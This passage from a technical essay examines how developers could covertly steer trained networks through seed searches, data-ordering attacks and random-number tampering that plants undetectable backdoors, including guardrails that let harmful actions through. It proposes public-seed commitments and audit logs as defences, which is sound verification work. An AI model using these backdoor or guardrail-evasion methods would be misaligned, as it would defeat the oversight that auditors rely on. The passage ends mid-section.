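A conventional seed such as 0 or 42 restricts the developer less than it seems to. If a small change to the code draws one extra random number at the start, every later step receives different numbers, so the developer can keep seed 42 and still try many runs. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, describes how researchers who keep adjusting a model in effect try many seeds without meaning to, even when the adjustments make no difference to accuracy.

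### What choosing among N runs can achieve

Suppose a single run shows some behaviour with probability p. A developer who trains N independent runs gets the behaviour at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than N·p. Choosing among the runs can therefore multiply the probability of an outcome by at most N. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit of influence, N runs give the developer at most log2 N bits, which is 6.6 bits for 100 runs, 10 for 1,000 and 13.3 for 10,000.

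Many behaviours are a matter of degree, such as how low a network's harm estimates are for a certain product. If the behaviour is normally distributed across runs, the most extreme of 100 runs in the direction the developer wants lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. This distance rises to about 3.2 for 1,000 runs and 3.9 for 10,000. For N runs, it grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N, while the compute needed grows in proportion to N. Only about one run in 3.5 million lies at least five standard deviations from the mean in that direction.

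By training a network repeatedly, a developer can get one that lets through an action it should block. Suppose the correct harm probability for an action is 2 per cent, and software blocks any action with an estimate above 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that the network's estimate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). About one run in 400 would then let the action through, so a developer who trains 1,000 times has about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one such network. The lowest estimate among the 1,000 runs would typically be about 0.4 per cent.

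The same search achieves much less if the developer wants to shift many unrelated answers. If the estimates for 100 products vary independently, and the developer picks the run with the lowest average out of 1,000, the typical estimate falls by only 0.32 standard deviations, from 2 per cent to about 1.7, because the average varies a tenth as much as each estimate. If a single tendency in the network drives all 100 estimates, they all fall to about 0.4 per cent. The shortcut in the BERT networks of McCoy and colleagues was a shared tendency of this kind. On sentences with subject and object exchanged, the best of the 100 networks scored about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

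### Ten thousand seeds in 83 hours

Picard openly ran such a search to find out how much the seed can change reported accuracy. He trained a small nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with each of the first 10,000 seeds. Training and testing took 30 seconds per seed on one V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, so the scan took about 83 hours. Accuracy averaged 90.02 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed gave 89.01 per cent and the best 90.83. The best was 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the 3.9 expected for the highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution.

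A second experiment used 500 seeds and a longer training time of one minute each. Average accuracy stopped rising after the 25th pass through the data, and the differences between seeds stayed as wide as before.

On ImageNet, Picard had enough compute for only 50 seeds for each of three networks, all starting from pre-trained weights. The standard deviations in accuracy were about 0.1 percentage points, and the best seeds were 2.1 to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 2.2 expected for 50 runs under a normal distribution. The best and worst seeds differed by just under half a point, which Picard thinks is still enough that computer-vision researchers might mistake it for progress.

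In his experiments, the slowest of the three ImageNet networks took about 3 hours and 40 minutes per seed, which gives an idea of how long a search over seeds would take.

| Runs | Most influence, in bits | Best run, in standard deviations from the mean | One V100, 30 seconds per run | One V100, 3 hours 40 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 50 minutes | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 8 hours | 5 months |
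| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.9 | 83 hours | 4 years |

A company with a thousand chips could finish the largest search in the table in under two days. For the largest models, searching over complete training runs would take too much compute, but the last stage of training usually takes far less than the first, and the BERT results show that fine-tuning alone can change a network's answers a great deal. If a commitment fixes the seed for pre-training but not for fine-tuning, a company can still search over fine-tuning runs.

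Jordan's later work on CIFAR-10 casts doubt on Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. By Jordan's formula for yes-or-no tasks, which is only a rough guide for ten classes, chance errors on 10,000 test images would by themselves produce a standard deviation of 0.22 points at this accuracy, almost the whole spread Picard measured. If Picard's networks really differed as little as Jordan's did, the best seed's lead of 0.81 points would shrink to about 0.02 on new photographs.

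A developer who selects for particular answers loses nothing in this way, because the finished network always gives the same answer to the same question.

### A bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor

The arithmetic so far needs a starting value for p, the probability that one run shows the unwanted behaviour. Bengio and colleagues give an upper limit on p for the worst behaviours in Theorem 5.26 of their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI.

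The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight by copying its weights to an outside server, and set a limit on the extra risk they accept. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the event by more than that limit, compared with a system that never answers. For instance, raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the log-odds by 2.3. The probabilities in this definition come from the Bayesian posterior, so a hazard that the data do not reveal does not count.

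The next step is to sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. In each band, a certain share of the predictors that random initialisation can produce are dangerous. R_shell is the largest such share in any band. Training may raise the share within a band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which it does so. The theorem then gives, at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

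The probability that a training run produces a dangerous predictor is the average of the dangerous shares in all bands, weighted by how often training lands in each band. No share exceeds C_bad × R_shell, so the average cannot exceed it. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, a run would produce a dangerous predictor with probability at most one in a million.

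The hard part is showing that the two factors are small. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches a set of predictors to which random initialisation gives probability zero. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because their training process contains no signal that rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that the optimiser responds to, such as the size of their gradients.

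They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would need many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If each misjudgement had a probability of one in a hundred and all were independent, the probability of them all occurring would be 10^(−20,000). They present this figure as an illustration and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

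The independence of the errors matters a great deal, though, because a network that underestimates one type of risk everywhere makes all 10,000 errors from a single cause. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix and derive a more detailed bound there. Dangerous predictors could be much more common than they estimate if harmful errors lie along flat directions, where changing the weights barely changes the loss. In the two-weight model, the difference w1 − w2 was such a direction.

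The appendix also includes a term that measures how much more often the actual rule for drawing the initial weights produces dangerous predictors than a neutral reference distribution would. Starting with harm probabilities near one half should make this term favourable.

Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate either factor directly. They suggest testing a claimed value of R_shell by training from many independent initialisations and searching for dangerous predictors with similar loss. Finding many such predictors would refute the claim, but the test cannot prove it. Direct sampling would yield no examples in the loss bands that matter most, because random initial weights almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's.

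### What a search over seeds does to the bound

Theorem 5.26 applies to one run of the training process. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss a developer who searches over seeds, so what follows is an inference from their result.

Suppose the probability that one run yields a dangerous predictor is at most 10^(−6). Among 1,000 independent runs, the probability that at least one does is at most 1,000 × 10^(−6), or one in a thousand. A developer who wants a dangerous predictor, and can recognise one, therefore has at most that chance of getting it. If the developer selects by a criterion unrelated to danger, the bound stays at one in a million. The one-in-a-thousand bound holds for any selection rule, because no rule can choose a dangerous predictor if none of the runs produced one.

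Whether a search is worrying depends on how rare the behaviour is. If the chance per run were 10^(−20,000), no conceivable search would find it. A search could easily find a modest bias that appears in one run out of a thousand, and such a bias would probably not count as dangerous under the theorem's definition.

The bound applies only to initial weights drawn from the assumed distribution. R_shell describes the predictors that honest random initialisation produces. If a developer sets the weights to particular values, or draws them from a different distribution that looks the same, the value of R_shell for honest weights is irrelevant. The N-fold limit also no longer applies, because a single run may be enough.

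### Tampering with nothing but the random numbers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for certain simple networks this kind of substitution is possible and practically impossible to detect. In the proof, the developer runs the prescribed training code on the prescribed data and changes only the source of the random numbers. The resulting network has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular trigger. Anyone who holds a secret key can reverse the network's answer by slightly altering almost any input.

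They illustrate the danger with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's own tests, but the firm can tell paying customers how to change a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the bank approves the loan.

The main construction uses random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by random weights from a normal distribution, adds up the results and takes the cosine. Training keeps these weights fixed and adjusts only the output layer, which combines the cosines into a yes or a no. In the tampered version, the random weights have a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their weighted sum, so the answer flips.

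The proof that nobody can detect this tampering assumes that a problem from cryptography, called continuous learning with errors, is hard. Anyone who could tell the tampered weights from ordinary ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible even for quantum computers and have built new encryption standards on them. The guarantee holds even if the observer sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative sums), relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

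A proof that the developer used exactly the committed code and data does not rule out a backdoor unless the auditor also knows where the random numbers came from. Such a backdoor also gives far more control than a search over seeds, because the holder of the key can choose which inputs to affect long after training.

The result is limited because both constructions leave the tampered layer exactly as the developer drew it, while gradient descent in an ordinary deep network changes every layer many thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial weights could survive such training. They prove that a different type of backdoor survives any amount of further training, but it adds components to the network, which would break a commitment to the code. The cosine backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an altered input and its original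 can subtract one from the other to get the key.

### Later results for deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to networks with many layers. Only the first layer's random numbers differ from those used in honest training, and the later layers train as usual. Their backdoor has the opposite effect, in that adding a secret pattern to an input changes the input considerably but barely changes the network's output. They note that such pairs of original and altered inputs could produce false negatives in sensitive systems. For a guardrail, that would mean failing to notice a harmful change.

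The theorem applies to networks whose first layer is a random matrix with normally distributed entries that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Such networks exist, but the theorem doesn't cover a standard language model because its first layer is trained along with the rest.

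Under these conditions, the guarantee is stronger than the earlier one in one respect, because even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish an honest network from a tampered one. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the observer's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, that is about 0.1. The backdoor's power, measured by how much closer the developer can bring two outputs than anyone without the key can, grows roughly as 2^(n/m). This part of the theorem, unlike the limit on detection, requires cryptographic assumptions. A preliminary experiment on small pictures of ankle boots showed the predicted effect.

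Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the backdoor that Goldwasser's group built for cosine networks. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well as the developer's. The backdoor is still undetectable but may give its owner no real advantage.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) modify the finished weights of standard image classifiers, both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, and hide the change under random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detection methods did little better than guessing. Because this attack changes the weights after training, an auditor who could repeat the committed run exactly would get different weights and detect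 the tampering. None of these works demonstrates a backdoor that starts only in the random numbers and survives the full training of a deep network in which every layer changes.

### Drawing the seed after the commitment

Goldwasser and colleagues mention three ways to prevent tampering with the random numbers. The auditor can supply them, the developer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together. They warn that proving the training was done faithfully takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

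Public randomness is a simpler way to supply the numbers. These are random numbers that a source outside the developer's control produces after the commitment, such as a national lottery draw or a beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The developer hashes the data, the code and the settings, together with a rule that names the source and the exact time of the draw. An outside party records the hash and its date.
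2. At the stated time, the source publishes its number.
3. Anyone can compute the seed by hashing the commitment together with the published number.
4. A standard generator, also named in the commitment, expands the seed into all the random numbers for the run.

The rule for deriving seeds from a public number must be unambiguous. If it refers only to "the lottery numbers of that week", the developer can choose among several draws and several ways of writing the numbers down. The rule should also cover every stage of training and every random choice. Combining the public number with a separate label for each purpose, such as "initial weights" or "fine-tuning", can provide as many independent seeds as the code needs.

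Drawing a public seed after the commitment prevents the private search, because the developer cannot test a seed that does not exist yet. For a single commitment, N falls to one. The public seed also prevents the substitution in the backdoor proofs, which requires the developer to choose the random numbers or at least their distribution. In the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, even honest random matrices map some pairs of distant inputs to nearly equal outputs, and tampering only lets the developer know which pairs. With a public seed, those pairs still exist, but the developer has no better chance of finding them than anyone else.

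Requiring a seed instead of a file of initial weights offers some protection, even if the developer chooses the seed. With a standard generator, a 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion sets of initial weights, so choosing among them can supply at most 32 bits of information, whereas a file of weights has no such limit. Trying different seeds should not produce the cosine backdoor, because ordinary random numbers have a negligible chance of showing the regularity it needs. The generator must be standard because a developer who writes a new one could build the altered distribution into it.

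Public randomness does not improve the network's learned prior, since a single run by an honest developer can still produce a harmful leaning by accident. A developer who wants to keep tuning the seed can commit to, say, five public seeds and a fixed rule that picks the network with the lowest held-out loss. The developer then cannot choose the network by hand, and auditors know how many runs there were.

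### Aborted runs and restarts

Large training runs fail often. Chips break, and sometimes the loss rises so sharply that the developer abandons the run or goes back to an earlier saved version. A developer who dislikes how a network is turning out can report such a failure and ask for a new seed. Three complete restarts let the developer choose among four runs, which amounts to two bits of selection.

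A developer who can get a replacement seed by reporting a fault gains more if that seed is known in advance. If the commitment lists a second seed, the developer can train both networks in private, compare them, and report a fault only if the second is preferable. If the behaviour is normally distributed across seeds, the better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If the replacement seed instead comes from a new public draw after the reported fault, the developer must decide whether to keep the first run without knowing the result of the second. The best policy is then to restart whenever the first result is below average, which gains 0.40 standard deviations on average.

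Restarting partway through a run can be much more effective than repeating whole runs. Suppose a developer saves the network at 20 points, trains two continuations from each point with different random numbers, and keeps the one it prefers. This takes about as much compute as two full runs. If the behaviour changes in 20 equal and independent steps, and the developer can see each change as it happens, the gain is 0.56 × √20, or 2.5 standard deviations, which is as much as picking the best of 100 complete runs. Real training is unlikely to meet these conditions, since some leanings may form early and others may not show until the end, but counting only finished runs is still not enough.

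The commitment can include rules to prevent the misuse of restarts. After a hardware fault, training should resume from the last saved version with the random number generator in the state it had at that point, so that the run continues with the same random numbers. The developer should also send an outside party the hash of each saved version at fixed intervals. If the developer later says that training went back to step 40,000, the outside party can check the weights against the hash for that step. If the recipe allows a restart when the loss rises sharply, the commitment should state how large a rise qualifies and what the code changes after the restart.

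A developer can still finish the run, dislike the result and release nothing, then publish a new commitment with a slightly different recipe and get a new seed. The outside party should therefore keep a list of all the developer's commitments, including those that never led to a release, and auditors should count each abandoned one as another run in N.

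## Fixing the order of the training data

A committed seed fixes the data order only if the code derives the whole order from it. Developers often arrange part of the order themselves, for instance by saving their best documents for the end of training. Anyone who controls the order can influence what a network learns without changing the examples, because gradient descent gives different results when it processes the same batches in a different order.

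### Why two orders give two results

Take two batches with losses a and b, and a learning rate η. If training uses the first batch first, the weights move from θ to θ − η∇a, where ∇a is the gradient of a. The second step uses the gradient of b at these new weights, which to leading order is

∇b − η·H_b∇a

Here H_b is the matrix of second derivatives of b, which describes how the gradient of b changes as the weights move. The two steps together end at

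θ − η∇a − η∇b + η²·H_b∇a

In the opposite order, the last term is η²·H_a∇b. The two end points therefore differ by

η²·(H_b∇a − H_a∇b)

Suppose the network has one weight, a = ½(θ − 1)², b = (3/2)(θ + 1)², and training starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.1. The gradients are θ − 1 and 3(θ + 1), and the second derivatives are 1 and 3. If a comes first, the weight goes to 0.1 and then to −0.23. If b comes first, it goes to −0.3 and then to −0.17. The formula gives a difference of 0.01 × (−3 − 3) = −0.06, which is exact here because both losses are quadratic.

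More training doesn't remove the difference. If the same two batches keep alternating, the weight after each round settles at about −0.62 when batch a comes first and about −0.46 when batch b does. The combined loss has its minimum at −0.5. A learning rate of 0.01 makes the gap about ten times smaller, so in a problem with a single minimum, a developer can make the order almost irrelevant by lowering the learning rate enough. But a deep network has many minima, and a small early difference can determine which one it reaches.

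Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, extend this expansion to N batches. The terms in η form a sum that is the same for every order. The terms in η² include one for each pair of batches (499,500 pairs for a thousand batches), and each of these depends on which batch comes first. In a random order these terms point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, but in a designed order they can add up. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, points out that the sum of aligned terms grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the sum of random terms grows only with its square root, which makes a hundredfold difference after 10,000 steps.

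### Counting the possible orders

There are 1000! ways to order a thousand batches, so a developer who can pick any order has about 8,500 bits of choice. If the developer also decides which examples share a batch, a single pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32 allows more than 500,000 bits of choice. Deriving the order from a 32-bit seed leaves at most 32 bits.

These numbers are upper limits on influence, since many orders lead to much the same answers. More importantly, a developer who can write down any order can use the network's gradients to design it, while one restricted to seeds has to try them one at a time, with a training run for each.

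A public rule and a seed drawn from public randomness have to determine the full list of batches. Publishing the list before training is not enough, because the developer may have designed it during a private trial run.

### Attacks that leave every example unchanged

Shumailov and colleagues tested an attack on the step that passes stored data to the training code. The attacker chooses which examples go into each batch but cannot alter an image, a text or a label. The attacker might control the disk, the operating system or the sampling software, and in a large training run different people may be responsible for each.

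A black-box attacker, who has the harder task, cannot see the network and knows nothing about the dataset beforehand. They watch the first epoch, one full pass through the data, and train a smaller network on the same batches. They use its losses to estimate which examples have high loss on the target network. A white-box attacker can read the losses from the target network itself, as could a developer who wanted to steer training covertly.

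The attacker has three methods. Reordering changes the order of the batches but not their contents. Reshuffling moves examples between batches but still uses each example once per epoch. Replacement repeats some examples and leaves others out, so it changes how much weight each example gets as well as the order.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for black-box attacks with batches of 32, across four ways of sorting the data by loss. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and AG News is a set of news items labelled by topic.

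| Dataset and network | Normal training | Reordering | Reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5 | 78.2 to 79.7 | 26.1 to 31.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 51.5 to 54.0 | 18.0 to 31.4 |
| AG News, small text classifier | 90.9 | 90.4 to 91.8 | 56.5 to 89.2 |

The image networks did even worse under reshuffling than the table suggests. They reached these scores in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only observing. After that, they mostly did no better than guessing.

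The effect of reordering is less certain. When the attacker drew new batches in every epoch and then reordered them, accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. The new batches also came with new random crops and rotations of the images, whereas the version in the table reused the old ones. Part of the twelve-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from repeatedly showing the network the same crops.

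A developer would notice a ruined network, so a backdoor is the more relevant threat for a commitment. Shumailov and colleagues created one by replacement. This works because a training step depends only on the combined gradient of a batch, so a batch of ordinary images can push the weights in nearly the same direction as a batch of images carrying the trigger. They tested it on VGG-16, another image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10.

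With batches of 32 and a flag-like pattern as the trigger, the white-box attack made the network give the attacker's chosen label to 91 per cent of test images. The black-box attack achieved 56 per cent. A normally trained network gave that label to 11 per cent, about the chance rate for ten classes, and a network trained on images that contained the trigger gave it to more than 99 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 78 and 81 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without an attack. A second trigger, made of white lines, achieved only 34 per cent with the white-box attack and 18 per cent with the black-box attack.

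Success also depended heavily on the chosen label and the batch size. In the text classifier, a trigger of fifty commas worked 69 per cent of the time with batches of 32, but only 5 per cent with batches of 128. Shumailov and colleagues caution that the text results are specific to their architecture. They also say that finding an exact match for a poisoned batch is intractable, so the attacker must approximate one, and that the ordering attacks need a sufficiently high learning rate. Their CIFAR-10 runs in the table used a learning rate of 0.1 with the Adam optimiser, a hundred times the usual default, which probably helped the attacker.

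They conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Committing to a seeded shuffle that uses every example exactly once per epoch would rule out this backdoor, because replacement visibly breaks that rule.

### Later work on order effects

A more recent attack, described in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), had a smaller effect, which the paper calls modest. The attack placed a short, deliberately chosen sequence at the start of training on 60,000 examples labelled with digits. By the fourth epoch, all four versions of the attack had lowered accuracy, but the network kept learning.

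LeDoux reports a far larger effect on an artificial task. He trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 9,973, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 9,973. The network saw 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs, over and over, in one of four orders:

- With a fresh shuffle in each epoch, it got 0.3 per cent of unseen pairs right after 5,000 epochs.
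- With one random shuffle that stayed the same in every epoch, it reached 99.5 per cent after 659 epochs.
- With the pairs sorted by the remainder of the first number after division by 99, it reached 99.5 per cent after 487 epochs.
- With the pairs sorted by their answers, it learned nothing.

The order also influenced how the network solved the problem. Networks that learn this task represent numbers as waves. With the third order, the strongest wave early in training had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. LeDoux found the same frequency with all six seeds he tried, although each seed also selected a different sample of pairs.

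This is a single-author preprint about a toy problem, and the result for fresh shuffles comes from one seed. When LeDoux used a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs, the network learned the task with a fresh shuffle too, and the fixed orders were only about 20 per cent faster. The effect also builds up over hundreds of identical epochs, while a large language model is trained on most of its text once or a few times. Still, a commitment has to specify whether the code shuffles once or in every epoch, because both can use the same seed and data.

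The evidence from language-model training is milder so far. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained on randomly ordered text with models trained on text sorted by three measures of linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same phases of training, and differences in stability narrowed in the larger ones. These measurements describe the course of training, not the finished models' answers. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) examines the output itself. It compares models trained on identical data from identical initial weights, with only the order changed, and reports that classifiers could still tell the models apart by their text.

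### Order compared with initial weights

The same seed usually sets both the initial weights and the data order, so most comparisons between seeds can't distinguish their effects. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used separate seeds to fine-tune BERT on four language tasks. One seed set the data order and the other set the initial weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006 per cent of the network's weights. They tried all 625 combinations of 25 orders and 25 sets of initial weights on each of three small datasets, and all 225 combinations of 15 orders and 15 sets on the fourth, larger one.

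On RTE, a task where the network judges whether one sentence implies another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points over all runs. The standard deviation averaged 6.6 points when only the data order varied and 6.7 when only the initial weights varied. Fixing either factor alone therefore removed almost none of the variation. If the two had contributed separately, fixing one would have removed its share, so most of the variation must come from how a particular order combines with particular initial weights. Training failed altogether for some combinations, which accounts for part of the spread.

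Dodge and colleagues also report that some orders are reliably better than others, because the best and worst orders on each dataset differed significantly. On the three small datasets, the evidence is weaker than the p-values of 0.003 to 0.011 suggest, because picking the highest and lowest of 25 averages after the fact would typically give a p-value of about 0.008 even if all the orders were equally good. On the largest dataset, film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, the p-value was 0.000013, which selection alone does not explain.

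In other experiments, data order and initial weights also had about equally strong effects. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained a language model with 300 million weights five times with different orders and five times with different initial weights. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0072 across orders and 0.0076 across initial weights, but five runs each are far too few to distinguish these values. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that neither factor affected accuracy on familiar data, but both affected off-distribution accuracy to a similar degree.

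Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found a case where the order of the training data mattered much more than the initial weights. They trained small networks to predict from census data whether a person has a high income, and measured the gap between the error rates for women and men after each epoch. The gap rose and fell at nearly the same times in runs with the same order but different initial weights (average correlation 0.94), but not in runs with the same initial weights but different orders (0.04).

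*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that order may matter somewhat more than initial weights in language models too, at least for how the influence of different kinds of text changes during training. It relies on versions of the PolyPythias models that were supposed to differ in only one of these two factors. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the original runs labelled as having different initial weights shared both their initial weights and their order. If the first paper's comparison used those runs, it can't separate the two factors.

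Outsiders discovered the mislabelling because they could examine versions of the network saved at the start of training. These versions also contain traces of the data order. The numbers that represent a rare token hardly change until the token appears in the training text, so the tokens whose numbers have hardly changed by a given step indicate which text the network has already seen.

### When order matters most

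In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked how late in training the data order can still change where the network ends up. They stopped an image classifier partway through training, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random image alterations. They then mixed the weights of the two finished networks in varying proportions. If the mixtures made hardly more errors than the two networks, both networks had ended in the same low-loss region.

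Every network except the smallest failed this test when copied at the very start of training, and the mixtures did no better than guessing. The outcome was settled early in training, however. On CIFAR-10, one network passed when copied after 1.5 per cent of training and another after 3 per cent. On ImageNet, the figures were 16 and 20 per cent. Giving the CIFAR-10 copies extra training time did not change the result, so the later copies did not pass just because they had less training left.

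This suggests that the data order early in training has the most effect on which basin the network ends in. Fine-tuning can have its own early phase that determines the basin, because the 100 BERT networks of McCoy and colleagues started from the same pre-trained weights and still ended in different basins.

The test of Frankle and colleagues measures only average error, so two networks in the same basin can still disagree on particular questions. Ganesh and colleagues found that the last batches strongly influenced the answers to such questions. They trained 1,000 saved networks from 50 runs further on the same sequence of batches. The longer the shared sequence, the more similar the networks' gaps between women and men became, whatever each network had seen before.

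Ganesh and colleagues could also deliberately shift accuracy between groups by reordering the data in a single epoch. They gave the final batches a chosen ratio of high to low earners among women and moved the leftover examples to the beginning, so the epoch still contained exactly the usual data. Overall accuracy changed little except at extreme ratios. They attribute the shift to the networks' uncertainty about groups with few training examples, which lets a few late training steps change the predictions for those groups.

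Their networks had a single hidden layer, and many developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which should reduce the effect of the last batches. A commitment should still cover the order of the late batches as well as the early ones, because the early batches can determine which general rule a network learns and the late ones can determine its answers in borderline cases.

### What a shuffling rule leaves open

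A rule such as "shuffle the data with this seed" sounds complete, but in practice several details can change the order it produces.

Training software often contains several random number generators, so the seed may not control the order of the data. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports that its seed set the initial weights but never reached the code that shuffles the data, so three runs with different seeds used the same order. This was an honest mistake, but a developer could use the same gap to choose the order separately. After the seed is drawn and before training starts, the developer should publish a hash of the complete list of batches. Anyone with the code can then recompute the list and check it against the hash.

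Even with a fixed seed, the result of a shuffle depends on the order of the list beforehand. A hundred data files can be listed in 100! orders, which gives about 525 bits of freedom. A developer who can rename or renumber files after learning the seed can use that freedom to search for a preferred training order. The commitment should therefore contain the exact ordered list of files and the position of each example within them.

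Training code often cannot shuffle a very large dataset all at once. It may read the files in sequence and shuffle only within a buffer of, say, 10,000 examples. If the developer has placed all the texts on one topic near the end of the files, they will still arrive near the end of training, and a public seed does little to prevent this. The commitment should require a shuffle of the whole dataset, or at least state the buffer size so that auditors know how much of the original order survives.

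**Document packing.** Language models train on token sequences of fixed length, so the code joins short documents together and cuts long ones. This determines which documents appear next to each other and where they are cut. Shuffling documents before packing gives different sequences from shuffling afterwards. The commitment has to specify the tokenizer, the packing method, the markers between documents, the treatment of leftover pieces, and whether the network can use the previous document in a sequence as context. The simplest safeguard is to hash the packed token sequences along with the original documents.

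**Curricula and changes of data mix.** Developers of large models rarely shuffle all their training data together. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of six open language models. The largest trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases, the second with an updated mix of data, and then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text in four further stages. During these later stages, the team introduced examples of AI agents at work so that the finished models would be good at such tasks.

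A staged data plan is a legitimate part of a training recipe, but the developer still chooses the order of the data. A developer who changes the data mix halfway through training may already know how the network answers certain questions. So before training starts, the commitment should list the stages, the data for each and the step at which each begins. If the developer wants to use earlier results to decide a later stage, that stage needs a new commitment with a new public seed, and auditors should treat the decision as one made with knowledge of the network.

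Fixing the order of the training data does not require unusual technology. The K2-Horizon models include two pairs in which both models trained on identical batches, so developers can already control the order closely enough to repeat it across different architectures.

### Batches skipped after a loss spike

Even a fully specified order can change during the run if developers leave out data in response to a loss spike, which is a sharp rise in the loss. Some spikes pass within a few steps, but others last longer and can damage the network. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the developers of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, saw roughly 20 spikes. Each time, they went back to a version saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The developers of OPT, another large language model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

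Newer projects still intervene in their training runs. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the predecessor of K2-Horizon, reports that most spikes occurred in the first 40 per cent of training and that a cluster of long ones led to a rollback. Its loss curve omits the stretches of training that restarts discarded, although a separate chart counts the spikes in them. The K2 Team has published the training logs of all six K2-Horizon models, so outsiders can check them for similar interruptions.

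Such decisions can be reasonable and still let someone influence the result. An engineer who may skip anywhere from 1 to 500 batches after a spike has about nine bits of choice. Over twenty spikes, that adds up to about 180 bits, far more than a 32-bit seed contains. The engineer couldn't use most of this freedom, because they would have to continue training from each option to see its effect on the network. But spikes tend to come early, when the order of the data can still determine which basin the network ends up in.

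A fixed rule for handling spikes removes the engineer's choice. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes an automatic procedure for Ling, a Chinese model with about 300 billion weights. When the code detects a spike, it skips that update and puts its data into later batches at random. If the spike persists, the code lowers the learning rate. A developer could commit to such a procedure in advance, provided the code states the exact threshold for a spike and uses the public seed to choose where the skipped data goes.

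Developers may also need to skip less data than they do. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers applied a strict rule that skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from recent values and restored the optimiser's earlier state. This only delayed the fast spikes they studied, and they suspect that the cause lies in the weights and the optimiser rather than in individual batches. The spikes in the COPUS runs all passed without intervention. A commitment could forbid skipping, at the risk of losing an expensive run, or allow it only under a rule written beforehand.

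If engineers have to depart from the rule, they should log the step, the reason and every batch they left out. Before they can see how the continued run turns out, they should send each log entry to the outside party that receives the hashes of the saved versions. Auditors can then compare the log with the committed order.

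## Checking that the published run was the run performed

Hashes, seeds, batch lists and logs describe a training run but do not prove that it took place. Repeating the run and comparing the weights seldom works as a direct check, because the same code, data and seed usually give different weights on different chips.

### Why the weights differ

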